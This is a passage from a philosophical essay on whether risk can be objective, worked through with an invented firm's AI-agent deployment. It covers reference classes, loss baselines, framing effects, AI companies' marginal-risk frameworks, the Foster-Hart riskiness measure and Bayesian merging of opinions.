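Suppose the firm's analyst now wants data to support her estimate of 0.02. She finds records of 200 year-long deployments of AI agents, four of which had a leak. That gives 2%, which matches her estimate. Then she notices that 30 of the 200 used agents from the same vendor as hers, and three of those 30 had a leak, which gives 10%. Of those 30, 25 had access controls like her firm's, and one of the 25 had a leak.

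| Reference class | Leaks | Leak rate | 95% interval | Firm's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI agents | 4 of 200 | 2% | 0.5% to 5% | $0.8m |
| This vendor's agents | 3 of 30 | 10% | 2% to 27% | $1.6m |
| This vendor's agents, with access controls | 1 of 25 | 4% | 0.1% to 20% | $1.0m |
| This deployment only | 0 or 1 of 1 | 0% or 100% | (not applicable) | $0.6m or $10m |

The 95% interval shows roughly which underlying rates are compatible with the count. In the last row, where a leak is certain, the annual loss is exactly $10m because the example allows at most one incident a year.

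The firm's agent belongs to all four classes. Using the class of this vendor's agents instead of all agents doubles the expected loss, although nothing about the agent has changed. This is the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and the analyst can't determine from the frequencies alone which group to use.

The classic solution is a rule from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, which Thorn describes in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* as using the narrowest class whose frequency one can judge reliably. For the firm, that rules out the 2%, because the data on the vendor are more specific. But the rule doesn't define "reliable", so an analyst who trusts a sample of 25 gets 4%, while one who insists on at least 30 gets 10%.

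The rule also gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose the firm is a bank, and the analyst knows that banks had leaks in one of 50 deployments, or 2%, and that this vendor's agents had a leak rate of 10%. She has no separate figure for this vendor's agents at banks and no data on access controls. Reichenbach advised against forming a judgement in such cases. Thorn considers it reasonable to conclude that the probability lies between the two rates, which would put the firm's expected loss between $0.8m and $1.6m. That range is more useful to a manager than no estimate, but the actual leak rate for this vendor's agents at banks could be below 2% or above 10%.

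Taken literally, the rule would also lead to the class in the last row, which contains only the firm's own deployment. Henry Kyburg, who first described this difficulty, proposed that a narrower class should override a broader one only if it gives conflicting information. Before the year is over, anyone can know only that the one-member class has a rate from 0 to 1, which doesn't conflict with 10%. Thorn thinks Kyburg was broadly right but that his exact condition gives the wrong result in some cases.

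Kyburg also noticed that people can construct misleading classes on purpose. For example, a class made up of the firm's deployment and the three agents from this vendor that leaked is narrow and has a leak rate of at least 75%, but nobody should rely on it. Reichenbach's successors usually ruled out such classes by requiring "projectable" properties, the kind that support generalisations, but didn't explain what makes a property projectable. Thorn tries to fill this gap with criteria for when a statistic is relevant.

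Salmon instead recommended the broadest class that is homogeneous, meaning that no further relevant property divides it into parts with different rates. The 200 deployments seem to fail this test, because this vendor's agents leaked 10% of the time and the others 0.6% (one of 170). If the four leaks had been distributed at random among the 200 deployments, the chance that at least three would have been from this vendor's agents is about 1.1%, so the difference is probably not luck.

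That is less convincing if the analyst went looking for differences. If she tried 50 independent ways of picking out 30 of the deployments, there is about a 43% chance that at least one would show a pattern this strong by luck. She can also hardly tell whether the vendor's 30 deployments form a homogeneous class, because only three of them leaked. If determinism is true, and the physical details of each deployment settle whether it leaks, then some property always separates the deployments that leak from those that don't, and the only fully homogeneous classes have rates of 0% or 100%. To get any other rate, she must limit which properties count as relevant, but Salmon's rule was supposed to determine which properties are relevant.

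### Why changing the interpretation does not help

Many philosophers have seen the reference class problem as a reason to give up frequentism. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that almost every interpretation of probability faces a version of it. On the classical interpretation, the probability depends on how someone divides up the possible cases. On the logical interpretation, it depends on which evidence is included. On the propensity interpretation, it depends on which features of the set-up are held fixed, such as only the servers an agent runs on, or both the servers and the staff. Even subjectivists face the problem if they think credences should follow frequencies or chances, since they must then specify which ones.

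Some theories avoid this problem, such as a subjectivism that requires only coherent credences. Hájek objects that they avoid it by specifying too little, and that they leave unclear why probability should guide anyone's actions. Being told to have coherent credences doesn't help the firm decide whether to install its agent.

Using all the relevant evidence may not settle the probabilities, because it is unclear what counts as relevant without appealing to probabilities. Hájek (2023) points this out in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* and compares the problem with one that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced. The vendor's name is relevant to a leak only if it raises or lowers the probability of a leak, which is what the analyst was trying to find out.

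Hájek responded by separating two problems. The metaphysical problem is that the agent seems to have no single probability of leaking. The epistemological problem is which of the many available probabilities the firm should rely on. He believed he could dissolve the metaphysical problem but not the epistemological one.

He dissolved it by taking conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually define the probability of A given B as a ratio:

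P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

This puts unconditional probabilities first. But sometimes the conditional probability is clear when P(B) is not. The firm's engineer may know how likely a leak would be if the managers connected the agent to the open internet, without having any probability that they will. In an earlier paper, *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek remarks that people had the concept of conditional probability long before mathematicians defined it. His example is Billy Joel's song *Piano Man*, in which a man is sure that he could be a movie star if he could get out of where he is.

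If probability always has two places, one for the outcome and one for the condition, the analyst's numbers no longer compete:

- P(leak | AI agent) = 2%
- P(leak | AI agent from this vendor) = 10%
- P(leak | AI agent from this vendor, with access controls) = 4%

All three can be correct at once. The mistake was to ask for the probability of a leak without saying given what.

### Is "probability given C" relative to a frame?

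A frame includes the basis for the probabilities, and C is a large part of that basis. An analyst who changes C therefore changes her frame and will often get a different amount of risk. So far, this supports step 4.

But once C is fixed, the probability may not be up to her. De Finetti put absolute space on his list of superstitions, but the comparison counts against him, because physicists who gave up absolute space did not conclude that speed is a matter of opinion. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and both are measurable facts. Likewise, a leak can have one probability relative to the vendor alone and another relative to the vendor and the access controls. Bradley quotes Antony Eagle making a similar point about chance. Eagle thinks chance depends on context, but that there is an objective fact about whether a given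 restriction is in place and what it rules out.

The comparison has limits. A subjectivist can reply that adding "given C" doesn't make a credence objective, because a conditional credence is still a credence. Treating P(leak | C) as a fact requires backing from frequencies, propensities, best-system chances or logical support. The firm's counts provide some of that backing, but they leave wide intervals.

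C must also be specific enough. The vendor's 10% is an average over 25 customers with access controls, who had one leak (4%), and five without, who had two (40%). If half of the customers had lacked controls and these rates had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been 22% with the same agent. The 10% therefore depends on the vendor's present customers as much as on its product. A claim that "AI agents have a 2% risk of leaking data" has the same weakness, because it describes whatever mix of agents and firms was in the records.

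The probabilities give a mixed result for inherent risk. Neither 2% nor 10% is the agent's own probability of leaking, and on Hájek's view there isn't one. But a probability can depend on a stated condition and still be independent of the person stating it. Step 5 would require a reference point fixed by the world, whereas objectivity seems to require only that people say which reference point they are using. The epistemological problem remains, since the firm has to act on some number. Two managers who accept all three conditional probabilities can still disagree about whether a sample of 25 is large enough to rely on.

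### Risk without probabilities

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard avoids these difficulties by defining risk without probability. His modal account, which counted the bite in the mailbox story as a risk, also allows for degrees of risk. A risk is greater when less would have to be different for the bad event to occur.

The modal account explains some cases better than probability does. For example, two agents might each have a 0.001 probability of spreading to other firms' systems in a given year. The first draws a random number between 1 and 1,000 once a year and, because of a bug, spreads if the number is 137. The second spreads only if three separate safeguards fail on the same day and nobody notices. Many people would feel that the firm running the first agent was at greater risk, since a single different number would bring disaster. Probability alone cannot explain that feeling, because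 it is the same for both agents, but the modal account can. The account also applies in a deterministic world, because worlds with slightly different starting points can be close to ours even if each unfolds in only one way.

The two agents also show why it matters that the distance between worlds has no clear definition. If distance means the number of things that would have to change, the agent with the bug is closer to disaster. If it means the size of the physical change, the other agent could be closer, because each safeguard might fail through one flipped bit while the random number might come from a bulky mechanical device. An analyst could define closer worlds as more probable ones, but then the two agents would be equally risky and the account would add nothing.

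Pritchard's definition also holds the "relevant initial conditions" fixed, and someone has to decide which those are. A bite was a very close possibility for Morantz if we hold fixed the live snake in the mail slot, but a much more distant one if we hold fixed only his habit of collecting the mail, since most people's mail contains no snakes. Choosing what to hold fixed is much the same task as choosing C. Here too, a statement about risk can be objective once the speaker has chosen, but the modal account doesn't determine that choice.

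## Fourth check: what are losses measured against?

The firm's expected loss depends as much on the $10m a leak would cost as on the 2% probability. Calling an outcome a loss requires a baseline to compare it with and a ranking that places it below that baseline. Suppose the firm earned $50m last year and was on course to earn $56m this year, but a leak drove customers away and it earned only $46m. The loss is $4m measured against last year, and $10m measured against what the firm would have earned without the leak. Risk analysts usually want the second figure because it isolates the leak's effect, but it compares the actual year with a hypothetical one.

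According to steps 2 and 6 of the argument, nothing in the world determines which baseline to measure losses against. This claim is easy to confuse with the psychological finding that people choose differently when someone describes the same outcomes from a different starting point.

### The disease problem

The best-known experiment on this comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia answered short classroom questionnaires that asked them to imagine the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. The outcomes were described as lives saved to one group of 152 students and as deaths to another group of 155.

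| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

Both rows describe the same two programmes. If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, and the gamble also leads to 400 deaths on average. In the first wording, the baseline is that all 600 die, so every survivor is a gain, while in the second the baseline is that nobody dies, so every death is a loss. Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses from a reference point and each additional life makes less difference than the one before. Saving 600 people doesn't seem three times as good as saving 200, so the students preferred the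 sure gain. Similarly, 600 deaths don't seem one and a half times as bad as 400, so they gambled to avoid the sure loss.

The difference of 50 percentage points is about ten times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. However, "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and some students may have hoped that a few of them would survive too.

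Tversky and Kahneman compare their students to a traveller who sees one mountain as taller than another, then moves and sees the reverse. She knows that some of her impressions must be wrong, even if she can't tell which. They add that people making decisions have no objective standard like "the true height of mountains", and that it is not obvious which preference the students should have given up.

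As in the lung cancer experiment that Slovic describes, the wording changed people's preferences but not the risk. The probability that all 600 people die is 0 under the sure option and 2/3 under the gamble, whichever wording a student reads. (Questions about AI risk are open to similar effects, which a later section covers.)

### Three true statements about one agent

A real choice of baseline changes what a statement means, not just how it sounds. Suppose incidents would cost the firm an average of $0.7m a year if a human team did the agent's work, and $1.1m if a rival vendor's agent did it.

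| Baseline | Expected loss under the baseline | The agent's $0.8m compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| No agent, and nobody does the work | $0 | $0.8m more |
| Human team | $0.7m | $0.1m more |
| Rival agent | $1.1m | $0.3m less |

All three comparisons are true, so an employee who opposes the agent can truthfully say that it adds $0.8m of risk, and its vendor can truthfully say that it cuts risk by $0.3m. Unlike the two descriptions in the disease problem, these statements contain different information. Anyone who knows that 200 of the 600 people will live can work out that 400 will die. But someone who knows only that the agent's expected loss is $0.1m higher than the human team's can't work out how it compares with the rival agent's without learning something about the rival.

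Step 6 therefore seems right about baselines, since nothing about the agent, the team or the rival makes one of these comparisons the real one. But this is not enough to establish the argument's conclusion because, as with conditional probabilities in the third check, the comparison is a matter of fact once someone has named the baseline. Converting between baselines is also easy, because changing the baseline raises or lowers every option's expected loss by the same amount. The human team therefore has the lowest expected loss and the rival agent the highest, whichever baseline the firm uses.

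The sign of the figure is less stable. The second check's lower bound of $0.8m applies to the agent's total expected loss. Installing the agent may not add any risk, because the firm may be replacing something with a higher expected loss.

Percentages depend on the baseline even more. The agent's expected loss is 14% higher than the human team's and 27% lower than the rival's, and its percentage difference from zero is undefined. People also respond to percentages when only the amount should matter. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a calculator, and 68% said yes when the calculator cost $15, but only 29% when it cost $125.

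The zero in the first row of the table is correct only if the firm loses nothing by leaving the work undone. A comparison can also leave out a relevant baseline. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, give the example of analysts in the 1970s who compared coal with nuclear power without considering ways to slow the growth in energy demand. A reactor might be a better choice than a coal plant but a worse one than improving insulation to reduce demand.

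Some baselines suit a decision better than others. Tversky and Kahneman describe a gambler who has lost $140 at the race track and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot. Measured from his present wealth, he could gain $140 or lose $10. Measured from the start of the day, he could break even or be $150 down. They call both reference points natural, and their theory predicts that he will be keener to bet if he measures from the start of the day. They cite evidence that bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day. The start of the day is a sensible baseline for judging how his day went, but the $140 is gone whether he bets or not, so he should decide by comparing the bet with keeping his $10.

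Someone with an interest in the outcome may choose a baseline to influence how others judge it. Tversky and Kahneman, citing the economist Richard Thaler, report that when American legislators debated letting shops charge more for credit-card purchases, the card industry asked them to call the difference a cash discount rather than a card surcharge. Calling it a surcharge makes the cash price the baseline, so people who pay by card feel they are losing something.

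### Targets and thresholds

A baseline can also be a target, so that any result short of it counts as a failure. Moving the target can reverse the ranking of two options, as in the power grid example, even when everyone agrees on the probabilities and losses. Suppose option A costs the firm $4m for certain, and option B has an even chance of costing nothing or $10m.

| Measure | A | B | Which is worse? |
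|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of losing more than $3m | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Probability of losing more than $5m | 0 | 0.5 | B |
| Expected loss | $4m | $5m | B |

Either line could be reasonable. A firm with $3m in reserve is certain to run out of money under A, so it might sensibly choose B, while a firm with $5m in reserve can survive A but has an even chance of failing under B. In both cases the line comes from the firm's bank balance, which is one of the circumstances and which an outsider could check. If a manager had picked the line because it was a round number, the verdict on A and B would depend only on her choice.

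ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", so under this definition every risk depends on an objective. Aven (2011), in *On how to conceptualise and describe risk*, asks whether there would be no risk "if objectives are not defined". Read literally, the definition implies that a firm with no objective for its customers' privacy runs no privacy risk, although its customers could still be hurt. A firm could also reduce its risk by lowering its objectives. If it aims for the agent to save $2m a year and the agent saves $1.5m, the firm misses its objective by $0.5m, but it would have met an objective of $1m.

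A defender of ISO's definition could reply that objectives don't have to be written down, and that nearly everyone has the objective of not being harmed. That reply works, but it makes "objectives" mean "whatever the affected people value", which is close to Aven and Renn's definition.

Aven also wants to keep the decision-maker's preferences out of the concept of risk. He rejects defining risk as expected disutility, in which the decision-maker scores how bad each outcome would be and averages the scores, weighted by probability. He thinks the scores would be largely arbitrary and that some decision-makers would refuse to assign any. In his view, analysts should be able to describe a risk without them, by setting out the possible events and consequences, how uncertain these are, and what knowledge the probabilities are based on.

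An analyst can follow this advice as long as she only has to describe the risks. For example, she could report a 2% chance that the agent exposes 40,000 customer records and a 10% chance of a two-day outage. The advice is harder to follow when someone asks her which of two options is riskier and the options could cause different kinds of loss.

### Weighing unlike losses

Fischhoff and Kadvany (2011), in *Defining risk*, conclude that how to measure risk depends on what people value. Fischhoff had made the same case with two colleagues in 1984. They called defining risk a political act, because a definition expresses the definers' view of how much each kind of harm matters. They then applied their approach to six competing energy technologies and found that the relative risk of each depended on the definition.

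Two technologies and some invented figures are enough to show how this happens. For each unit of electricity, technology X kills 2 workers and 1 member of the public, and technology Y kills 0.5 workers and 2 members of the public. Let w be how much a death among the public counts compared with the death of a worker:

score = worker deaths + w × public deaths

| Weight w | X | Y | Which is riskier? |
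|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | X |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Equal |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | Y |

Someone might set w at 2 because workers are paid for the danger and can quit, while people living near a power plant did not agree to it. Someone else might insist on 1 because they think every death should count equally. They can agree on every figure in the accident records and still disagree about which technology is riskier, and more accident data would not resolve that disagreement.

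The disagreement has limits, because everyone whose weight is below 1.5 will agree that X is riskier. If X killed more workers and more members of the public than Y, everyone who counted deaths as bad would agree that X is riskier, whatever their weight (the fifth check covers such cases).

According to *The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis* (2015), a review in *Science*, analysts make ethical judgements, such as the choice of the weight w, when they set the terms of an analysis. A reader who sees only the final scores of 4 and 4.5 can't tell what weight the analyst chose, so analysts should publish w with their scores.

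### Risk before controls

Auditors measure inherent risk against yet another baseline, a company without its controls. The difficulty is deciding what the company is like without them. Suppose that two things protect the firm's data. The firm's access controls limit the files the agent can open, and the vendor has trained the agent to refuse requests for confidential information. With invented figures, the probability of a leak in a year is:

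| | Training in place | Training removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Access controls in place** | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| **Access controls removed** | 0.10 | 0.30 |

If outage and spread still contribute $0.6m between them, the firm's expected loss is $0.6m plus $10m times the probability of a leak, which comes to $0.8m with both protections in place. The risk before controls is $0.9m if only the training counts as a control, $1.6m if only the access controls do, and $3.6m if both do. There is no obvious limit to what an analyst could count as a control. The office door has a lock and criminal law deters some thieves, so the risk before controls would be higher still if those counted too.

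The analyst can't solve this by giving each control a share of the credit, either. Removing the access controls raises the expected loss by $0.8m if the training stays, but by $2.7m if the training is gone, because the two prevent some of the same losses. "Risk before controls" has no definite size until somebody lists the controls to remove. This causes auditors little trouble, because their standard concerns a company's own controls over its accounts, so two auditors will usually remove much the same controls.

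AI companies have no such convention. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta typically tests a model without its safety mitigations to establish what it calls the risk baseline, and later assesses the "residual risk" that remains with the mitigations in place. But the first assessment already accounts for how Meta plans to release the model and which tools the model will have. If Meta plans to offer a model only through its own products, that restriction seems to be part of the situation rather than a mitigation. A company that counted restricted access as a mitigation would probably report a higher risk before mitigations for the same model.

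### The baselines that AI companies use

AI companies increasingly estimate how much danger a model adds to the danger that exists anyway. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call this marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk under the baseline

They contrast marginal risk with absolute risk, which here means the total amount of risk rather than, as in Kaplan and Garrick, risk independent of any observer. They consider marginal risk generally sensible as a measure and easier to estimate, because catastrophes are too rare to provide good evidence about the total. The baseline might be human performance on the same task, the models available in 2023, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry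 body, similarly describes developers as weighing marginal risk against "static historical standards" fixed at one point in time.

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models.

| Company and date of framework | What the company compared its model with |
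|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A developer that has passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer's model with high or critical capability and no comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar capabilities and weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without "this particular model" |
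| Microsoft, February 2025 | Other tools and information, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Publicly available research and existing tools |

The companies revise these documents often. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* listed the same Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind versions. By June 2026, OpenAI also had a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compares with the company's older framework.

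A change in Meta's wording affects the baseline. Its first framework set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, but version 2 refers to whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one. If two companies each release a model that could guide the same attack, neither model uniquely enables it, since the attacker could use the other, but both might contribute substantially. A competitor's release alone could therefore take one of Meta's models below the old threshold but not necessarily below the new one, although Meta still defines some thresholds by how much "uplift", or extra help, a model gives.

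Anthropic and OpenAI both gave reasons for considering competitors. Anthropic said that if another developer had already passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, relaxing its own would add little risk. OpenAI said that such a developer would limit how far OpenAI could reduce the risk. This reasoning is fairly convincing when an attacker needs only one capable model and can get it elsewhere. Even then, as Williams and colleagues point out, an attacker might do more harm with two slightly different models than with either alone.

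The reasoning is much weaker for accidents, which become more common as more people use a model. Suppose a rival's chatbot has 10 million users and gives dangerous medical advice to 20 in every million of them each year, or 200 people. A larger company has 100 million users and stricter safeguards, so 5 in every million get such advice, or 500 people. If the larger company relaxes its safeguards to match the rival's, its figure rises to 2,000. The total more than triples, from 700 to 2,200, even though neither chatbot is worse than one that was already on the market.

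A baseline that moves with the market can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each new model may be 5% riskier than the riskiest one available, the risk doubles after 15 releases, even though every release passes the test. Companies that measured against the models of 2023 would notice the doubling, but over time they would also blame new models for dangers people would face anyway. In its framework, OpenAI limited the problem by promising to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That would stop OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards, but a careful company could still weaken its own most of the way to a careless competitor's level.

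Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They mention a European transport principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. That standard also compares a product with its competitors, but with the best of them rather than the worst.

Comparing safeguards also requires information that companies often lack. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the capability threshold for stronger protections, but it applied those protections anyway. A company that can't always tell whether its own model has passed a threshold will have more trouble judging a competitor's model, especially when the competitor keeps some of its safeguards secret.

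### A measure that needs no chosen target

The best reply to all this would be a measure of risk that comes straight from the possible gains and losses, with no target or personal attitude to risk added. Foster and Hart (2009), in *An Operational Measure of Riskiness*, propose one for gambles. They call it objective because it depends only on the gamble and not on the person deciding whether to take it. Each gamble has a critical level of wealth, R, below which it is risky to accept. If g is the amount won or lost, R is the solution of

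E[log(1 + g/R)] = 0

where E is the expectation value. For an even chance of winning $120 or losing $100, this becomes

½ log(1 + 120/R) + ½ log(1 − 100/R) = 0

(1 + 120/R)(1 − 100/R) = 1

20/R = 12,000/R²

R = 600

So the gamble's riskiness is $600. A gambler who has exactly that much multiplies her wealth by 1.2 if she wins and by 5/6 if she loses, so one win and one loss bring her back to $600. If she starts with $300 and repeatedly stakes the same proportion of her wealth, one win and one loss leave her with $280, and in the long run she will almost certainly lose nearly everything. If she starts with $1,200, one win and one loss leave her with $1,210, and in the long run she will grow richer. None of this depends on how she feels about losing, and the $600 comes from the gamble itself, unlike the $3m and $5m lines.

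But the measure still needs several inputs. A later paper, *A wealth-requirement axiomatization of riskiness* (Foster and Hart, 2013), uses "risk" in the simplest sense, facing particular gains or losses "with given probabilities". The list of outcomes and the probabilities therefore have to come from somewhere else, and the difficulties of the second and third checks remain. The problem of weights also remains, because R is an amount of money, so an analyst who wants to include deaths must first put a price on them.

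R also still depends on a baseline, because gains and losses are measured from the wealth a person would have if she declined the gamble. If declining would cost her $20, she stands to gain $140 or lose $80, and R falls to about $187. If declining would earn her $20, she stands to gain $100 or lose $120. That gamble loses money on average, so the equation has no solution. Declining a casino bet usually costs nothing, so the baseline is obvious, but a firm choosing between an agent, a human team and a rival agent still has to choose which alternative to use as the baseline.

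The equation also assumes that gains can make up for losses. If the prize rises from $120 to $200 and the possible loss stays at $100, R falls from $600 to $200. People who think that risk depends only on what someone can lose would call the two gambles equally risky. Economists have proposed other measures that also use only payoffs and probabilities, but they don't always rank gambles in the same order as R.

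The table of incidents contains only losses, so the firm has to include some benefit to apply the measure to its agent. Suppose the agent saves $2m a year in wages. The firm then gains $2m in a year without incidents, gains $1m after an outage, loses $8m after a leak and loses $498m after spread. With the original probabilities, R is about $518m.

Most of that comes from the worst outcome, because R must be larger than the biggest possible loss. Suppose an engineer thinks of another incident, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a cost of $1,000m, and lowers the probability of no incident by the same 1 in 10,000. The expected loss rises only from $0.8m to $0.9m, but R rises to about $998m. Using R would spare the firm from choosing a target, but the result would depend more heavily on whether its engineers had thought of the worst possible incident.

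## Fifth check: which findings hold in every reasonable frame?

Foster and Hart looked for one measure of risk that everyone could use. A defender of inherent risk can instead accept that there are many reasonable frames and look for findings that all of them share. According to step 5 of the argument, an amount of risk can be independent of a frame only if there is a closed outcome set or an absolute reference point. The main objection to this step is that it leaves out agreement between frames. If everyone who assesses a risk sensibly must get the same result, the result doesn't depend on who does the assessing, even though each of them has a standpoint.

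Objectivity has often meant something like this. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart quote the philosopher Charles Peirce, who wanted a method of inquiry by which "the ultimate conclusion of every man shall be the same." They also quote Savage and two colleagues, who wrote in 1963 that different opinions approximately merge as evidence comes in, and that this is one reason people call empirical research objective. But Nielsen and Stewart argue that rational people who share their evidence can keep disagreeing.

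### What relativity keeps fixed

Kaplan and Garrick's comparison with Einstein shows what such findings could look like. In special relativity, no steadily moving observer has a privileged standpoint, but the theory has rules for converting one observer's measurements into another's, and some quantities are the same for all of them.

For example, suppose a spaceship passes the Earth at 60% of the speed of light and a lamp on board flashes twice. A passenger measures 4 seconds between the flashes, which for her happen in the same place. An observer on Earth measures 5 seconds, during which the lamp travels 3 light-seconds. Both of them can calculate a quantity called the interval:

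interval² = time² − distance²

Passenger: 4² − 0² = 16

Observer on Earth: 5² − 3² = 16

Anyone who knows the ship's speed can also work out the passenger's figures from the observer's.

Risk has some conversion rules of this kind. Dividing deaths per employee by tons mined per employee gives deaths per ton, and an analyst who knows the expected loss of each alternative can convert a risk measured against one baseline into a risk measured against another. But no such rule converts one analyst's priors into another's, since Bayes' theorem covers only how one analyst updates her own probabilities on new evidence.

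It is less clear whether risk has anything like the interval. In the earlier notation, an inherent amount of risk, A(c, F), has to be the same in every frame F. A realist could limit this to reasonable frames, and could also settle for less than equal amounts:

| What all reasonable frames share | Condition |
|---|---|
| The amount | A(c, F) = A(c, F′) |
| A lower limit m | A(c, F) ≥ m |
| A ranking of two situations, c and d | A(c, F) < A(d, F) |

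### The same evidence, the same risk

Kaplan and Garrick aimed for equal amounts. Their first definition of risk gives each scenario a single probability. For their second, they imagine taking the same course of action a great many times and counting how often each scenario happens. That frequency, φᵢ, would be a measurable number, but nobody knows it in advance, so the analyst spreads probability over its possible values:

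R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ)}

Besides putting the probability of a leak at 2%, the firm's analyst might say she is 90% confident that fewer than 5% of deployments like hers have a leak. The result is a family of risk curves, each with a level of confidence. Kaplan and Garrick call this definition of risk "absolute" because they hold that identical evidence must lead to the same family.

They also provide a common scale for confidence. Suppose a basket holds well-mixed coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Someone who is as confident that a horse will win as that she will draw a coupon numbered 632 or lower gives the horse a probability of 0.632. Two people who use this scale know what each other's numbers mean, but they may still give the horse different probabilities, just as two people who both use kilograms may guess different weights for the same parcel.

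For the numbers to match, the evidence has to determine the prior. Kaplan and Garrick show how they would get a prior for a turbine shutdown at a particular power plant. They start with general knowledge of the design and add the records of other plants that the analysts consider similar. Two analysts could both follow Bayes' theorem but choose different plants, or one could start from the uniform prior and the other from the Jeffreys prior. In the second check, those two priors gave answers that differed by a factor of about two.

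New evidence can even push people further apart. Nielsen and Stewart give a coin-toss example, which can be adapted to the firm. Suppose one of its two servers has a security hole. One engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the hole is in server 1, and her colleague thinks the chance is 90%. They toss a fair coin to decide which server will run the agent. Before the toss, they agree that the agent has a 50% chance of running on the server with the hole. The toss selects server 1, so the first engineer now puts that chance at 10% and her colleague puts it at 90%. They learned the same fact and neither made a mistake. If the toss had selected server 2, they would have disagreed by just as much.

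Jaynes could reply that the engineers did not start with the same information. Presumably each had some reason for suspecting a different server, and they should have compared those reasons before tossing the coin. Comparing reasons would probably resolve many real disagreements, but it doesn't help when there is nothing left to compare, as with scenarios nobody has thought of. Analysts could agree to use the Jeffreys prior in such cases, but their figures would then match only because they had adopted a convention.

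Sometimes people can agree on how strong a piece of evidence is without agreeing on a probability. In the second check, unusual traffic at night multiplied an engineer's odds of a leak against a backup by six. Anyone who agrees that a leak is six times as likely as a backup to produce such traffic must also multiply their own odds by six, whatever those odds were. Nielsen and Stewart show that evidence pushes two people in opposite directions only if they disagree about which way it points:

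P₁(E | A) / P₁(E | not A) < 1 < P₂(E | A) / P₂(E | not A)

The two engineers meet this condition, because the coin's choice of server 1 is reassuring to one of them and alarming to the other.

### How far shared data bring people together

People who start with different priors often end up close together anyway. A beta prior, written Beta(a, b), treats an analyst's initial opinion like an earlier record of a incidents and b trials without one. After k incidents in n trials, her probability for the next trial is

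(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Suppose one analyst starts with Beta(1, 1), which is the uniform prior, and another with Beta(1, 19).

| Shared record of leaks | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 19) |
|---|---|---|
| No trials | 50% | 5% |
| 1 in 50 | 3.85% | 2.86% |
| 4 in 200 | 2.48% | 2.27% |
| 20 in 1,000 | 2.10% | 2.06% |

If a leak costs $10m, the two analysts initially put its contribution to the expected loss at $5m and $0.5m. After 1,000 trials they put it at $0.210m and $0.206m, a difference too small to matter to the firm. But for an event with no trials, their probabilities stay at 50% and 5%, however much they learn about unrelated events. If that event would cost $500m, they put its contribution to the expected loss at $250m and $25m. A harm that no AI system has yet had the opportunity to cause belongs in the first row of the table.

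Agreement can also be less useful than it looks when the loss is very large. In the second check, the uniform and Jeffreys priors gave probabilities of an unlisted incident after 10,000 quiet agent-years that differed by only about 0.005 percentage points. But if the incident would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is about $10 million a year under the uniform prior and $5 million under the Jeffreys prior.

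The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that opinions merge under far more general conditions than this. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, their theorem covers two people who have different priors and watch the same data indefinitely. It measures their disagreement by the largest gap between their probabilities for any event:

d(P, Q) = largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

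If P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, a person with prior P is certain that this distance will shrink towards zero. Absolute continuity means that every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes this as agreeing on what events are possible.

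The condition allows very large disagreements, such as 99% against 1%, but not one between zero and one in a million. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a prior of zero stays at zero. Suppose a sceptic gives the spread of the firm's agent to other systems a probability of zero, and an engineer gives it 0.001. By the theorem, the sceptic is certain that they will come to agree, because he expects years without spread to lower her estimate. The engineer is not certain, because she thinks the agent may spread, and the sceptic could not then use Bayes' rule to update his probabilities. Until the agent spreads, his expected loss for it is $0.3m and hers is $0.8m.

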